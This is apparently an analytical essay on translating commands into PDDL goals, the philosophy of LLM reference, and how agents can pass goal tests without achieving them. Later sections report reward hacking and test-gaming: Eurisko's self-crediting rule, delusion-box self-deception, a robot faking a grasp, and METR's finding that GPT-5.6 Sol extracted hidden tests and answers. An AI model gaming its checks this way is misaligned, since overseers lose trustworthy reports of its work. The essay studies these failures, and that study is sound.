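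The LLM could also plan by itself. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared six LLMs, which wrote out the actions themselves, with a small LLM they had trained to write problem files for a planner. On delivery tasks, the small LLM with the planner succeeded 78 percent of the time, and the best of the six succeeded 56.8 percent of the time. But in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a recent Gemini model solved about 97 percent of a set of planning problems with or without PDDL. Another advantage of a formal goal is that the programmer can read it before the robot moves.

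### Three goals for one sentence

The LLM might translate "Put Ann's mug on the tray" in any of these ways:

```
; a named mug
(:goal (on M7 T1))

; any mug that Ann owns
(:goal (exists (?x) (and (mug ?x) (owns Ann ?x) (on ?x T1))))

; any mug
(:goal (exists (?x) (and (mug ?x) (on ?x T1))))
```

In the kitchen described above, moving M7 to the tray achieves all three goals. But if the goal is for any mug, the planner may choose Ben's instead. As with the two versions of the Soar goal test, a second mug of Ann's would satisfy the goal for any mug of hers but not the goal that names M7.

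Philosophers call a goal about a particular thing *de re* and a goal about whatever fits a description *de dicto*. Ben's sentence allows both readings. If he wants to repair a chip in the rim, he wants M7, even if Ann has since given it to him. But he may want Ann to have her own mug at breakfast. In that case, if she broke M7 last night and bought a new one, he wants the new one, and the goal that names M7 can no longer be achieved.

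A description in a PDDL goal has to be true at the end of the plan, which may not be what the speaker meant. Suppose the domain file also has an action for giving a mug to another person. A planner could then put Ben's mug on the tray and have him give it to Ann. This plan achieves the goal that a mug Ann owns is on the tray, but not the goal that names M7, because the translator used the description only to choose that mug.

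To make that choice, the translator needs to know who owns what. Balyo and colleagues first gave the LLMs the whole problem file, but accuracy fell when the file was long, so they kept only the list of objects and their types. They also told the LLMs to avoid quantifiers such as "exists", because complicated goals were often wrong. Both changes made sense for their games, where testers write instructions such as "Eliminate bot b1", but would work poorly for Ben. The LLM would receive a list containing two mugs, M7 and M9, but not the fact that Ann owns M7. Telling it to avoid quantifiers would also make it less likely to write the goal that leaves the choice of mug to the planner.

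### Checking what a problem file means

A planner can detect that a problem file breaks the rules of PDDL or that no plan exists, but a file for the wrong task may pass both checks. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) therefore built *Planetarium*, a benchmark of 145,918 task descriptions, each with a correct problem file. The tasks are to stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles.

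Two correct files can look different, so the benchmark needs a way to compare them. A program first turns each file into a graph of objects and facts. It then adds any unstated facts that must be true once the goal is achieved. For instance, if the goal is for every ball to be in a room, the robot's grippers must be empty. Finally, it looks for a way to pair the objects in one file with those in the other so that the graphs match.

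The comparison has two modes, one for each kind of goal. Planetarium uses a restricted form of PDDL in which a goal is a list of facts about named objects and cannot use "exists". A file for "make a tower of height 3" therefore has to name three blocks, although any three would do. For such tasks, the program compares the initial facts and the goals separately, so any blocks can fill the places in the tower. When the identity of the blocks matters, the program compares the initial facts and goals together, so a block that starts in one place must be the same block that ends up in another.

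GPT-4o, a leading LLM in 2024, wrote files that followed the rules of PDDL 96.1 percent of the time. A plan existed for 94.4 percent of its files, but only 24.8 percent described the right task. The best result, 34.2 percent, came from a smaller model that Zuo and colleagues had trained on similar examples. In many of the errors, the LLMs added object types that the domain file didn't have, probably because they had seen other versions of these well-known tasks. Scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored the types, so the 24.8 percent figure doesn't measure how often GPT-4o understood the descriptions.

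Comparing files in this way would also miss the error that matters most to Ben. Suppose the correct goal is (on M7 T1) and the LLM writes (on M9 T1). If we swap M7 with M9 and Ann with Ben, the set of initial facts in the kitchen file doesn't change, but the wrong goal becomes the right one, so the two files count as equivalent even in the stricter mode. This is Putnam's exchange of objects again. It does no harm in a benchmark, where blocks exist only in the file. But the robot's M7 is already anchored to a particular mug, so a test for the kitchen would have to keep the names of anchored objects fixed.

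### Newer tests of whole problem files

Planetarium's scores are now two years old, although *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, still cites them. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, with a procedure closer to practical use. They accepted a file if it followed the rules of PDDL and the domain file, a planner found a valid plan, and the same LLM, in the role of critic, found no mismatch with the description. Otherwise the LLM could revise the file up to twice. Afterwards, the researchers compared the results with reference files. These are the figures when the prompt included one worked example:

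| Tasks | Accepted | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| AutoPlanBench: blocks, balls and tiles | 75.0% | 71.4% |
| AutoPlanBench: depots, logistics and satellites | 48.3% | 65.0% |
| Tasks with durations or numerical quantities | 73.3% | 6.7% |

On Planetarium, about a third of the accepted files didn't match. On the depot, logistics and satellite tasks, the checks more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting files that did match. The comparison in the last two rows is strict, so some files that failed it may still have been usable, but 6.7 percent is still very low. Rosa and colleagues report the same general pattern for two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

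The critic was the only check that compared the file with the English description, and it was unreliable. When the researchers examined 24 outputs by hand, they agreed with it on 13. It had rejected eight files that were faithful to the description and accepted three that weren't.

Repairing a file until a planner can solve it may make the translation worse. On the depot, logistics and satellite tasks, the share of matching files fell from 71.7 to 65 percent during repair. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a delivery task in which the LLM leaves out a road between two places, the planner finds no route, and the LLM adds the road. This is the right repair if the description mentioned the road, but the planner would also find a route if the LLM added a road that doesn't exist. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) warns that an LLM may also weaken the goal. If Ann's mug were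 in a locked cupboard, for example, changing the goal to any mug would let the planner find a plan.

A formal file can include the right actions for a task and still get its goals wrong. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026), the files that LLMs wrote directly in PDDL for scheduling tasks had 99.08 percent of the right actions but scored only 1.06 percent on goals. A planner could still solve files with missing goals, but its plan might leave out work that the task required. Only 0.1 percent of the plans were correct. This rose to 79.3 percent when the LLMs first set out the structure of the task in an intermediate form, so the planner could handle many of these tasks once it had the right file.

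### Tests of goals alone

LLMs do much better when they only have to write the goal. Balyo and colleagues, who work at the planning company Filuta AI, collected 90 goals from its employees for eight domains, half of them based on video games. More than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL and hadn't seen the domain files. Six LLMs from 2025 were right in 92 to 96 percent of cases, and only one response in total broke the rules of PDDL. An expert reviewed every response that wasn't identical to a reference, so an unusual but correct formula could pass.

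These figures are consistent with the lower ones above, because the LLMs had far less to write. Unlike Planetarium, the test also included goals that couldn't be expressed with the predicates in the domain file. These made up half of the goals, and the correct response was to say that they were inexpressible. In the shooting game, for example, "Eliminate bot b1" was expressible, but "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun" wasn't. Each LLM wrote a formula for two to four of the 45 inexpressible goals. This had happened often with an early version of the prompt, until the researchers added reasons why a goal might be inexpressible.

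In the kitchen, the same mistake could produce a goal that any mug would satisfy. If the domain file had no predicate for ownership and the object list didn't say which mug was Ann's, the LLM should report that it can't express Ben's request. If it instead drops "Ann's" and translates the rest, the planner will find a plan, and nobody will notice the error until the robot brings Ben his own mug. An error rate of a few percent might be acceptable for games, where a tester can run the test again. For a robot, it depends on how much harm an error could do, which is greater with medicines than with mugs.

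Researchers can count these errors on benchmarks because someone has written down the right answers. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that new domains have no such answers. Nobody has a reference file for what Ben said this morning, and only he can settle what he meant.

### Judging predicates from an image

The planner also needs a list of the facts that are true at the start, and the robot must check whether on(M7, T1) is true at the end. One option is to give the camera image to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, and ask it whether each predicate is true. ViPlan, a benchmark from 2025, tests this on stacks of blocks and simulated household tasks. Compared with asking the models directly for actions, planning with their answers about predicates worked better on the blocks but worse on the household tasks.

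Small error rates matter here because a planner needs many facts at once. If a planner needed 20 facts, and a model judged each one correctly 95 percent of the time with independent errors, the model would get all 20 right only about 36 percent of the time.

The errors may not be independent, because a model can take its answer from the text instead of the image. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite studies in which vision-language models did this and failed simple visual questions. In their own experiments, they gave six models conflicting images and texts. The models generally gave more weight to the more reliable source, but less consistently than an ideal observer would, and many answers copied the text. So if the prompt mentions that the arm has just put the mug on the tray, a "yes" to "Is the mug on the tray?" is weaker evidence than it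 seems.

A robot can ignore its instructions in a similar way. Xie and Alanwar tested a neural network that controls a robot from images and commands. When only the command identified the task, the robot followed it in 97 percent of trials. When the layout of the scene identified one task and the command asked for another, it never followed the command. The layout had made the command unnecessary during training, and the network had apparently learned to ignore it. Translating Ben's sentence correctly into on(M7, T1) every time wouldn't help with such a controller.

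### Putnam's machine and its apples

People who use LLMs as translators may wonder whether the models' words refer to anything. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam imagined a machine that could talk convincingly about apples but had no sensors and couldn't recognise one. It only produced sentences in response to sentences, so two such machines could keep talking to each other even if the rest of the world disappeared. Putnam concluded that the machine didn't refer to apples at all. Its programmers had seen apples, but he thought this connection was much too weak, since the machine would go on talking in the same way if apples ceased to exist.

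The point about apples ceasing to exist is not very convincing, because people still refer to Napoleon, who ceased to exist long ago. Putnam could answer that people are connected to the world in many other ways, but then his argument depends on those connections, not on whether the machine would carry on unchanged without apples.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that LLMs' words can refer because of where they come from. According to Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, they hold that an LLM learns from words that people have used to refer to things, not from bare strings of letters, and that those uses link the words to their referents. Someone who knows almost nothing about the mathematician Peano can refer to him by using his name as others have, and perhaps an LLM can too. Putnam had argued in 1975 that a person who can't tell an elm from a beech can refer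 to elms, because other people know the difference.

This works better for "Peano" than for "Ann". The training text mentions many people called Ann, but probably not the one in Ben's house. If "Ann" in the LLM's output refers to her, it must be because Ben used the name in his command.

### Meaning without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a history of use is enough. They argue that words have a literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that LLMs lack them. Their main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita says this because she mistakes a cricket bat for the animal. Everyone else sees the cricket bat and assumes she is talking about it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think her sentence is still false, because she intended to talk about an animal. If an LLM produced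 the sentence without any such intention, nothing would determine which kind of bat it was about.

The word "bat" poses a difficulty for Mandelkern and Linzen because it has two histories of use, and something has to determine which one the LLM is continuing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to every word, because people could have adopted different conventions for any of them. They argue that a speaker's intentions determine which conventions apply, for example whether "boot" has its British meaning of part of a car or its Canadian meaning of footwear.

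One possible reply is that an LLM does distinguish the two bats. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) explains that these models represent a word differently depending on the words around it, so "play" gets different numbers in "the children play" and "theatrical play". If the numbers for "bat" lead the model to go on to write about wings and caves, this seems a reasonable basis for saying which word it used. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably object that such a state is not an intention, but then they need to explain why only an intention could determine which word was used.

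Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can supply the missing connection to the world. In their account, whether a model's internal states refer depends on whether they carry information about the world and whether training selected them for doing so. Neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient. They think models trained on people's ratings of their answers are good candidates for having states that refer. This is close to Millikan's account of functions, with people's ratings determining what counts as a mistake.

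Two later papers make weaker claims for LLMs. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that LLMs get around the grounding problem without solving it, because they use text that people have already connected to the world. An LLM clearly fails the zero commitment condition, which Floridi had helped to formulate. Rhee thinks LLMs may have a derivative form of reference. On this view, reference is a pattern of use, which includes telling Paris in France from Paris in Texas and accepting corrections, rather than a single link between a word and a thing. Training turns traces of this pattern in human language into numerical relations inside the model.

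According to both papers, LLMs have at most derived reference, in the sense used for M7. That seems the most defensible view of an LLM that has only text. But Rhee's patterns of use distinguish famous cities better than they distinguish two blue mugs from the same set, because nobody has written about the mugs.

Floridi and colleagues also offer something useful for translation. The same prompt can come from people in different situations, and an LLM that makes a statement can avoid error by saying only what is correct in all of them. For a goal, the equivalent is to find an outcome that satisfies every reading of the command. As long as M7 exists and Ann owns it, the translator could write:

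```
(:goal (and (on M7 T1) (owns Ann M7)))
```

If Ann still owns M7, it will satisfy Ben whether he wants that particular mug or just a mug of Ann's. If she has given it away, no single mug will satisfy both readings of his request, and the robot needs to ask which he meant.

### The wrong formula in meaningful words

None of the translation errors described here depends on whether an LLM's words refer. Suppose Ann's sister, who knows PDDL, translates Ben's command by hand. Her words refer if anyone's do, but if she assumes that Ben just wants something to drink from, she may write a goal that any mug would satisfy, and the robot may bring the wrong one.

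Suppose Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the LLM's output is meaningless. If the output is (on M7 T1), the planner will still match M7 with an entry in the object list, and the arm will still go to the object the tracker has attached to that entry. M7 was already connected to the mug before the LLM wrote anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from LLMs' outputs. They also set aside cases in which an output takes its meaning from the user's prompt, which is arguably what happens when an LLM translates Ben's command.

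Ben needs a way to find out which formula the LLM chose. Rosa and colleagues suggest that future systems could explain the PDDL file back to the user. A paraphrase may not be enough, because the goal that names M7 and the goal for any mug of Ann's could both be paraphrased as "Ann's mug will be on the tray", and Ben would approve either. It would be better to ask him about a case where the goals differ, such as "If I can't find this mug, may I bring another one of Ann's?"

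## Goal tests that succeed when the world is not as intended

Even if the goal was translated correctly into on(M7, T1) and the tracker has attached M7 to Ann's mug, the goal test can pass while the mug is somewhere else. This happened by accident when the mug tipped off the rim of the tray. A program that searches for ways to pass its test may also find such cases and select them, because they often take less work than moving a mug.

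### Passing the test with the mug on the counter

The program may itself write on(M7, T1) into memory, as happened in the first run of the Soar program. Suppose the programmer has since fixed the operator that did this and added another that can change any relation in memory, so that the program can correct tracking errors. During look-ahead, the program tries both operators in substates, and the goal rule matches each time. Moving the mug takes about sixty cycles, while changing the record takes one. If the program selects the quicker of two successful operators, it will change the record and leave the mug where it is.

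A robot that can't write the relation directly may still be able to make its sensor report it falsely. From one corner of the kitchen, the mug on the counter lines up with the tray behind it, and software that judges positions from a single image reports that the mug is on the tray. The robot can pass the test by driving to that corner. Every rule then works as the programmer intended, and the error arises earlier, when the camera captures the mug in an image.

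The test may also measure something that usually, but not always, accompanies success. Suppose the programmer has put a scale in the tray and made the test depend on a reading of 350 grams, the weight of Ann's mug. A 350-gram bag of rice would pass, and so would the gripper if it pressed down on the tray with the right force. In both cases the scale is accurate and the memory records its reading correctly. The error is the assumption that only a mug would produce that reading. Anyone who thought the goal meant nothing more than passing the test would have to deny that there was an error.

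Each failure needs its own repair. Locking the memory doesn't keep the robot out of the corner, a second camera doesn't stop an operator from rewriting the record, and neither stops a bag of rice from passing as a mug if the test checks only weight. Newell and Simon's definition of a problem doesn't help, since under it a generator that keeps producing false passes is a good one.

### Eurisko's rule H59

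One symbolic program learned to improve its own record. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how it searched for new concepts in several fields and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. The program designed a fleet of imaginary ships that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981, and when the organisers changed the rules, it won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

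Eurisko stored each concept and each heuristic as an entry with named slots, much as M7 has a type, a colour and an owner. Some slots recorded where an entry came from, and others rated its worth on a scale from 0 to 1000. The ratings changed with experience. The worth of energy guns, one of the weapons in the game, started at 500 and fell to 100 as ships that carried them kept losing simulated battles. Other things being equal, Eurisko chose heuristics with a higher worth.

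One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat couldn't see what was so good about it, so he monitored the rule and found that whenever a new conjecture with a high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. An article on the web forum LessWrong says that the rule credited itself with creating other useful heuristics, but Lenat's paper mentions only conjectures. The conjectures may well have deserved their ratings, but H59's own rating depended on a record of discoverers that it had falsified.

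Lenat tells the story in a single paragraph and prints neither the rule nor a trace of the run, so it is an anecdote from the program's author. It is still good evidence that a purely symbolic program can come to write favourable records about itself without anyone planning it. Eurisko generated many rules and favoured those with high ratings, and H59 happened to raise its own rating, which it could do without wanting a high score.

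The repair was awkward because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He finally put a small part of the code out of reach of the rest of the system. This went against the design, in which rules could examine and change almost everything, including other rules. The kitchen robot's programmer could do the same by letting only the rules that interpret sensor data create an "on" relation. That would disable the operator that rewrites the record, but the robot could still drive to the corner.

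### Ring and Orseau's delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked which kinds of agent would interfere with their own inputs if they could. In their model, the agent and its environment take turns, with the agent sending an action and the environment returning an observation. The history is the list of all actions and observations so far. A utility function gives each history a number, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected total utility. How much later utility counts towards that total depends on the type of agent.

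The delusion box sits between the environment and the agent. It is a function d that turns the environment's observation into the one the agent receives:

```
observation received = d(observation sent)
```

The agent chooses d as part of its action. It can leave the observations unchanged, or it can have the box turn every image of the kitchen into an image of a mug on a tray.

One of their agents has a goal that it can reach only once. Its utility is 1 at the moment when its observations satisfy the goal and 0 otherwise, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the robot needs four steps to fetch the mug but only one to produce a convincing image with the box. It isn't certain that the box exists, and gives this a probability of P. By Ring and Orseau's argument:

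```
value of using the box:      more than P × 1/2
value of fetching the mug:   less than 1/16
```

The box is the better choice when P exceeds 1/8, so the robot doesn't need to be confident that it can deceive itself, provided that doing so is quick.

An agent that receives a reward as part of each observation will also use the box, because it can set the reward to its maximum at every step. If it earns an average reward of r without the box, it will start using the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not before. For an average reward of 0.8, that threshold is about 0.83. An agent that tries to predict its observations will use the box to make them predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use the box consistently, because data it made up would teach it nothing new about its environment. That agent would be of little use to Ben, because the location of his mug matters to its goal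 only as something to learn.

Ring and Orseau call these results statements backed by arguments because most of them aren't theorems with proofs. They also assume that the agents have unlimited computing power and have explored enough to suspect that there is a box. No real robot is like this, but the central point doesn't depend on computing power. If utility depends only on observations, then two histories with the same observations have the same utility, and the agent has no reason to prefer the one in which the mug has moved.

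### Scoring the inferred state of the kitchen

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Bill Hibbard proposed calculating utility in two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then assigns utility to the states it infers using the model. These may include latent variables, which the agent never observes directly. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. They are out of sight as he writes, but he is content because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. A film about unhappy dogs wouldn't change that belief, because he knows a film isn't evidence about his kitchen.

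The difference appears when the robot can either fetch the mug, which works nine times out of ten, or cover its camera lens with a photograph of the mug on the tray. When uncovered, the camera always shows correctly whether the mug is on the tray.

```
Utility 1 if the image shows the mug on the tray:
  fetch        0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
  photograph   1.0 × 1 + 0.0 × 0 = 1.0

Utility 1 if the mug is on the tray, according to the model:
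  fetch        0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
  photograph   0.0 × 1 + 1.0 × 0 = 0.0
```

With the first utility function, the robot covers its lens. With the second, it fetches the mug. Hibbard's general formula for the second kind is

```
u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)
```

where h is the history, q is the learned model and z is one of the sequences of states that the world may have gone through. The agent calculates the utility of each sequence, weights it by its probability and adds up the results.

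The history contains the robot's own actions as well as its observations. The actions are needed because the robot can discount the photograph only if its calculation takes into account that it covered the lens. The second robot has no more direct access to the mug than the first. Both calculate with what is in memory, but the second makes better use of it. Hibbard says that utility would ideally depend on the actual state of the environment, but that this is impossible, which Fodor's formality condition also implies.

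In one of Hibbard's examples, a variable in the environment keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent earns utility by correctly guessing the next value. If it observes the variable, it guesses correctly on three of every four steps and half the time on the other, for an average utility of 0.875. If it replaces its observations with ones it chooses, it can only guess at random, and the average falls to 0.5. If its guesses were instead scored against its observations, it could choose observations that matched every guess and average 1.

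Hibbard acknowledges that two examples aren't a general proof, and that in a fully predictable world, an agent that has learned the right model gains nothing by continuing to look. Kitchens aren't fully predictable, so the quality of the model is the more practical worry. Hibbard's method removes a reason for the robot to deceive itself, but the robot can still be mistaken. If a guest covers the lens while the robot is switched off, the robot may infer that the mug is on the tray and give itself the maximum score.

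A mistaken model can bring back the original problem. Suppose the robot has never seen a photograph, and its model gives a 95 percent chance that a mug is on the tray whenever the image shows one, whatever is in front of the lens. Covering the lens with a photograph of a mug now scores 0.95, while fetching a mug scores 0.9. In the note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that his method needs an accurate model but says that inaccurate models cause much simpler disasters anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. That is true, but a model can be accurate about almost everything and wrong about one shortcut, which a robot that searches for the highest score is unusually likely to find.

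The result also depends on how the robot evaluates changes to its own memory. If it checks whether its future model will contain on(M7, T1), writing that relation into the model scores 1. If it uses its present model to predict where the mug will be, the same edit scores 0, because it doesn't move the mug. Similarly, Hibbard proves that an agent won't replace its utility function if it judges the replacement by its present function, provided that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program and that the agent makes the change only for a strict gain.

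Hibbard's largest assumption is that some algorithm will match the designer's specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", to the right part of the agent's model. The designer needs this algorithm because the agent has to learn its model, so she can't write the utility function in the model's own terms. The specification may match nothing, or more than one thing. For "Ann's mug is on the tray", the algorithm would have to find the part of the model that stands for Ann's mug, and a revision of the model might undo the match.

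### Yudkowsky's external referent

A decade earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had tried to design a goal that a program would neither tamper with nor defend against correction. His subject was future AI systems that would benefit people and not harm them, which he called Friendly. He distinguished three ways in which a system could represent this goal, and labelled the concept G0025, much as McDermott had advised. Applied to the mug, they are:

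1. Achieve whatever the goal entry in memory describes.
2. Achieve on(M7, T1), which is the goal by definition.
3. Achieve the thing outside the program that on(M7, T1) describes, perhaps imperfectly.

A robot with the first kind of goal can replace on(M7, T1) with on(M7, K1), which is already true because the mug is on the counter. The second kind rules this out, since changing the entry wouldn't put the mug on the tray. But if Ben says he meant the other tray, a robot with the second kind of goal refuses the correction because it predicts that accepting it would leave M7 off T1. With the third kind, the correction is useful information about what the robot was trying to achieve all along.

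Yudkowsky called the third kind external reference semantics. The system treats its description of the goal as a hypothesis and gives it a probability. If a plan has a 90 percent chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90 percent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 percent chance of achieving the actual goal. The system then has a reason to ask questions, because it could do better if it knew more.

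He illustrated the value of asking the programmer with a program that is 90 percent sure that some action is Friendly. If the action is Friendly, she has an 80 percent chance of saying so and a 0.01 percent chance of objecting. If it isn't, she has a 1 percent chance of approving and a 90 percent chance of objecting. Otherwise she says nothing.

| What the programmer says | Probability that the action is Friendly |
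|---|---|
| Approves | 99.86% |
| Says nothing | 95.24% |
| Objects | 0.10% |

These results depend on the assumption that the programmer responds differently to the two kinds of action. If she approved of 80 percent of both, her approval would leave the probability at 90 percent. So something must determine what the goal is about, independently of what the program records, and the program's evidence must depend on it. Giving the program a slot labelled "external referent" isn't enough. For Ben's command, the goal could be about the arrangement he had in mind when he spoke, and his later answers are evidence of that arrangement. They would stop being evidence if the robot pestered him until he said yes, because he would then say yes wherever the mug was.

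Yudkowsky warned that if signals can adjust a system's goals, those goals will turn into stand-ins for the signals unless someone defines the system very carefully. In one of his imagined dialogues, an AI concludes that its real goal is its programmer's satisfaction and offers to rewire the programmer's brain. He also acknowledged a circularity, since a young AI would trust its programmers' statements partly because they had told it to. He didn't think this was fatal, because the statements might be reliable. But if the AI had an independent reason to distrust its programmers, another assurance from them wouldn't remove that reason.

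Friendliness, unlike a mug, is not an object that Ben can point to, so Yudkowsky needed something else to determine what the goal was about. According to the Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI*, a summary of his book, the AI would also learn what causes people's moral judgements and use those causes to correct the judgements. He hoped this process would lead to much the same result whichever team built the AI. If it led to several results, it would be unclear which of them the original description approximated.

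Yudkowsky's proposal is therefore more useful as advice on how a system should treat its goal than as a theory of what the goal refers to. It gives good reasons to let people correct the description of the goal and never to count a change in that description as progress. But it doesn't explain why the goal refers to one thing outside the system rather than another, and he conceded that a program that follows a concept to its referent only reaches more of its own contents.

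### False success in neural networks

Learned systems can pass tests in the same ways, without any token like M7. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated agents without writing a goal test. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learned to do what they preferred. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that one robot meant to grasp objects instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

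This case resembles the robot in the corner of the kitchen, except that it misled people instead of vision software. It shows that a human judge is no safeguard if they see only what the camera shows. But the example is old, and it was a single, easily fixed failure in a simulation.

The more recent evidence concerns software tasks. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol is a large language model, not a symbolic problem solver, so its results are not direct evidence about whether a token in a Soar program refers to a mug. They are relevant because METR also has to decide from a test's output whether the model has done a task.

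METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A person who gives the expected answer has usually solved the problem, but a model that finds the answer in the source code can pass the test without solving it.

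The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the second row. Judging by other benchmarks and the general trend, METR believes the model isn't far beyond its competitors.

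METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software for running agents. It adds that prompts and task wording can affect the rate, so the rate isn't purely a property of the model. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI's own documentation also acknowledges instances of cheating.

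These figures cover only the cheating that METR detected. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. If a later model appears to cheat much less, it may have stopped cheating or become better at hiding it. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

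## What becomes of a goal when the system's model of the world changes

Hibbard's method works only if some part of the robot's model stands for Ann's mug, and a better model may have no such part. A change in the world can cause a similar problem even if the model stays the same.

Suppose the mug falls off the counter during the night and breaks into five pieces. In the morning, Ben says, "Put Ann's mug on the tray." The robot's model can represent where a mug is, but not that it is broken. Its rules therefore don't determine whether on(M7, T1) requires all five pieces, only the largest one, or an object that no longer exists. Ben can settle this by saying what he wants. If he plans to glue the mug together, he wants all the pieces, but if he wants to pour coffee, he can't use any of them. Once Ann has glued the mug together, most people would call it the same mug, even with a splinter missing,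 and the programmer could add a rule that treats it as the same.

Now suppose the robot gets a new model that describes the kitchen as particles and contains no mugs. The simplest translation of the goal requires all the atoms that made up Ann's mug on Monday to be on the tray. But the mug loses a few atoms whenever Ben washes it, so the robot could never achieve this goal. If 99 percent of the atoms are enough, the robot could grind up the mug and pour the powder onto the tray. Requiring the atoms to be in the shape of a mug excludes the powder, but may also exclude a mug without its handle. The 99 percent rule and the shape rule agree as long as the mug is whole, so Ben couldn't tell which one the robot was using by watching it fetch an intact mug.

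### Translating new states into old ones

An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model of its environment but its utility function still applies only to the old one. The term comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), where "ontology" means such a model. In the paper's example, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its programmer has defined temperature by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them.

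Defining utility in terms of the agent's inputs would avoid the crisis, but de Blanc rejects this because the agent might then manipulate those inputs, as with the delusion box. He wants to translate the original utility function instead.

His models have a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with certain probabilities, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. The actions and observations are the same in both models. A map, φ, translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The agent can then evaluate a new state s by averaging the old utilities U:

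```
new utility of s = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t)
```

Here t is a state of the old model, and φ(t | s) is the probability that φ assigns to t as the translation of s.

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a second map, from the old model to the new one. With good maps, the agent can predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. The same should work in the other direction, and corresponding states should produce similar observations. A program starts with random maps and keeps adjusting them to reduce the total mismatch.

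He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five. The best map from ten runs of the program was:

| Square in the new model | Translation into the old model | New utility |
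|---|---|---|
| 1 | Square 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Square 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Square 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | Square 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Square 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore still go to the right end. But this goal was easy to translate, because the agent can see when it is at the right end. If its goal had been to stand on square 3 of the original four, the same map would give a utility of 1 to square 4 and about 0.5 to square 3. That is sensible if the programmer meant the square next to the right end, but wrong if she meant the third square from the left. Both descriptions fitted the same square in the old model, so we can't tell from the old utility function which one she meant.

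Two identical mugs would cause a worse problem. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on how their states are labeled. If no observation distinguishes Ann's mug from Ben's and the arm moves both in the same way, a map that exchanges the two mugs matches the structure as well as the correct map does. This is Putnam's exchange of objects again, although the shared actions and observations rule out most other exchanges. To choose the correct map, the program would also need the record of which mug Ben held up on Monday.

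De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He presented it to start a discussion, and it is a useful first attempt because it turns a vague worry into a calculation that readers can check.

### A person's model and the robot's model

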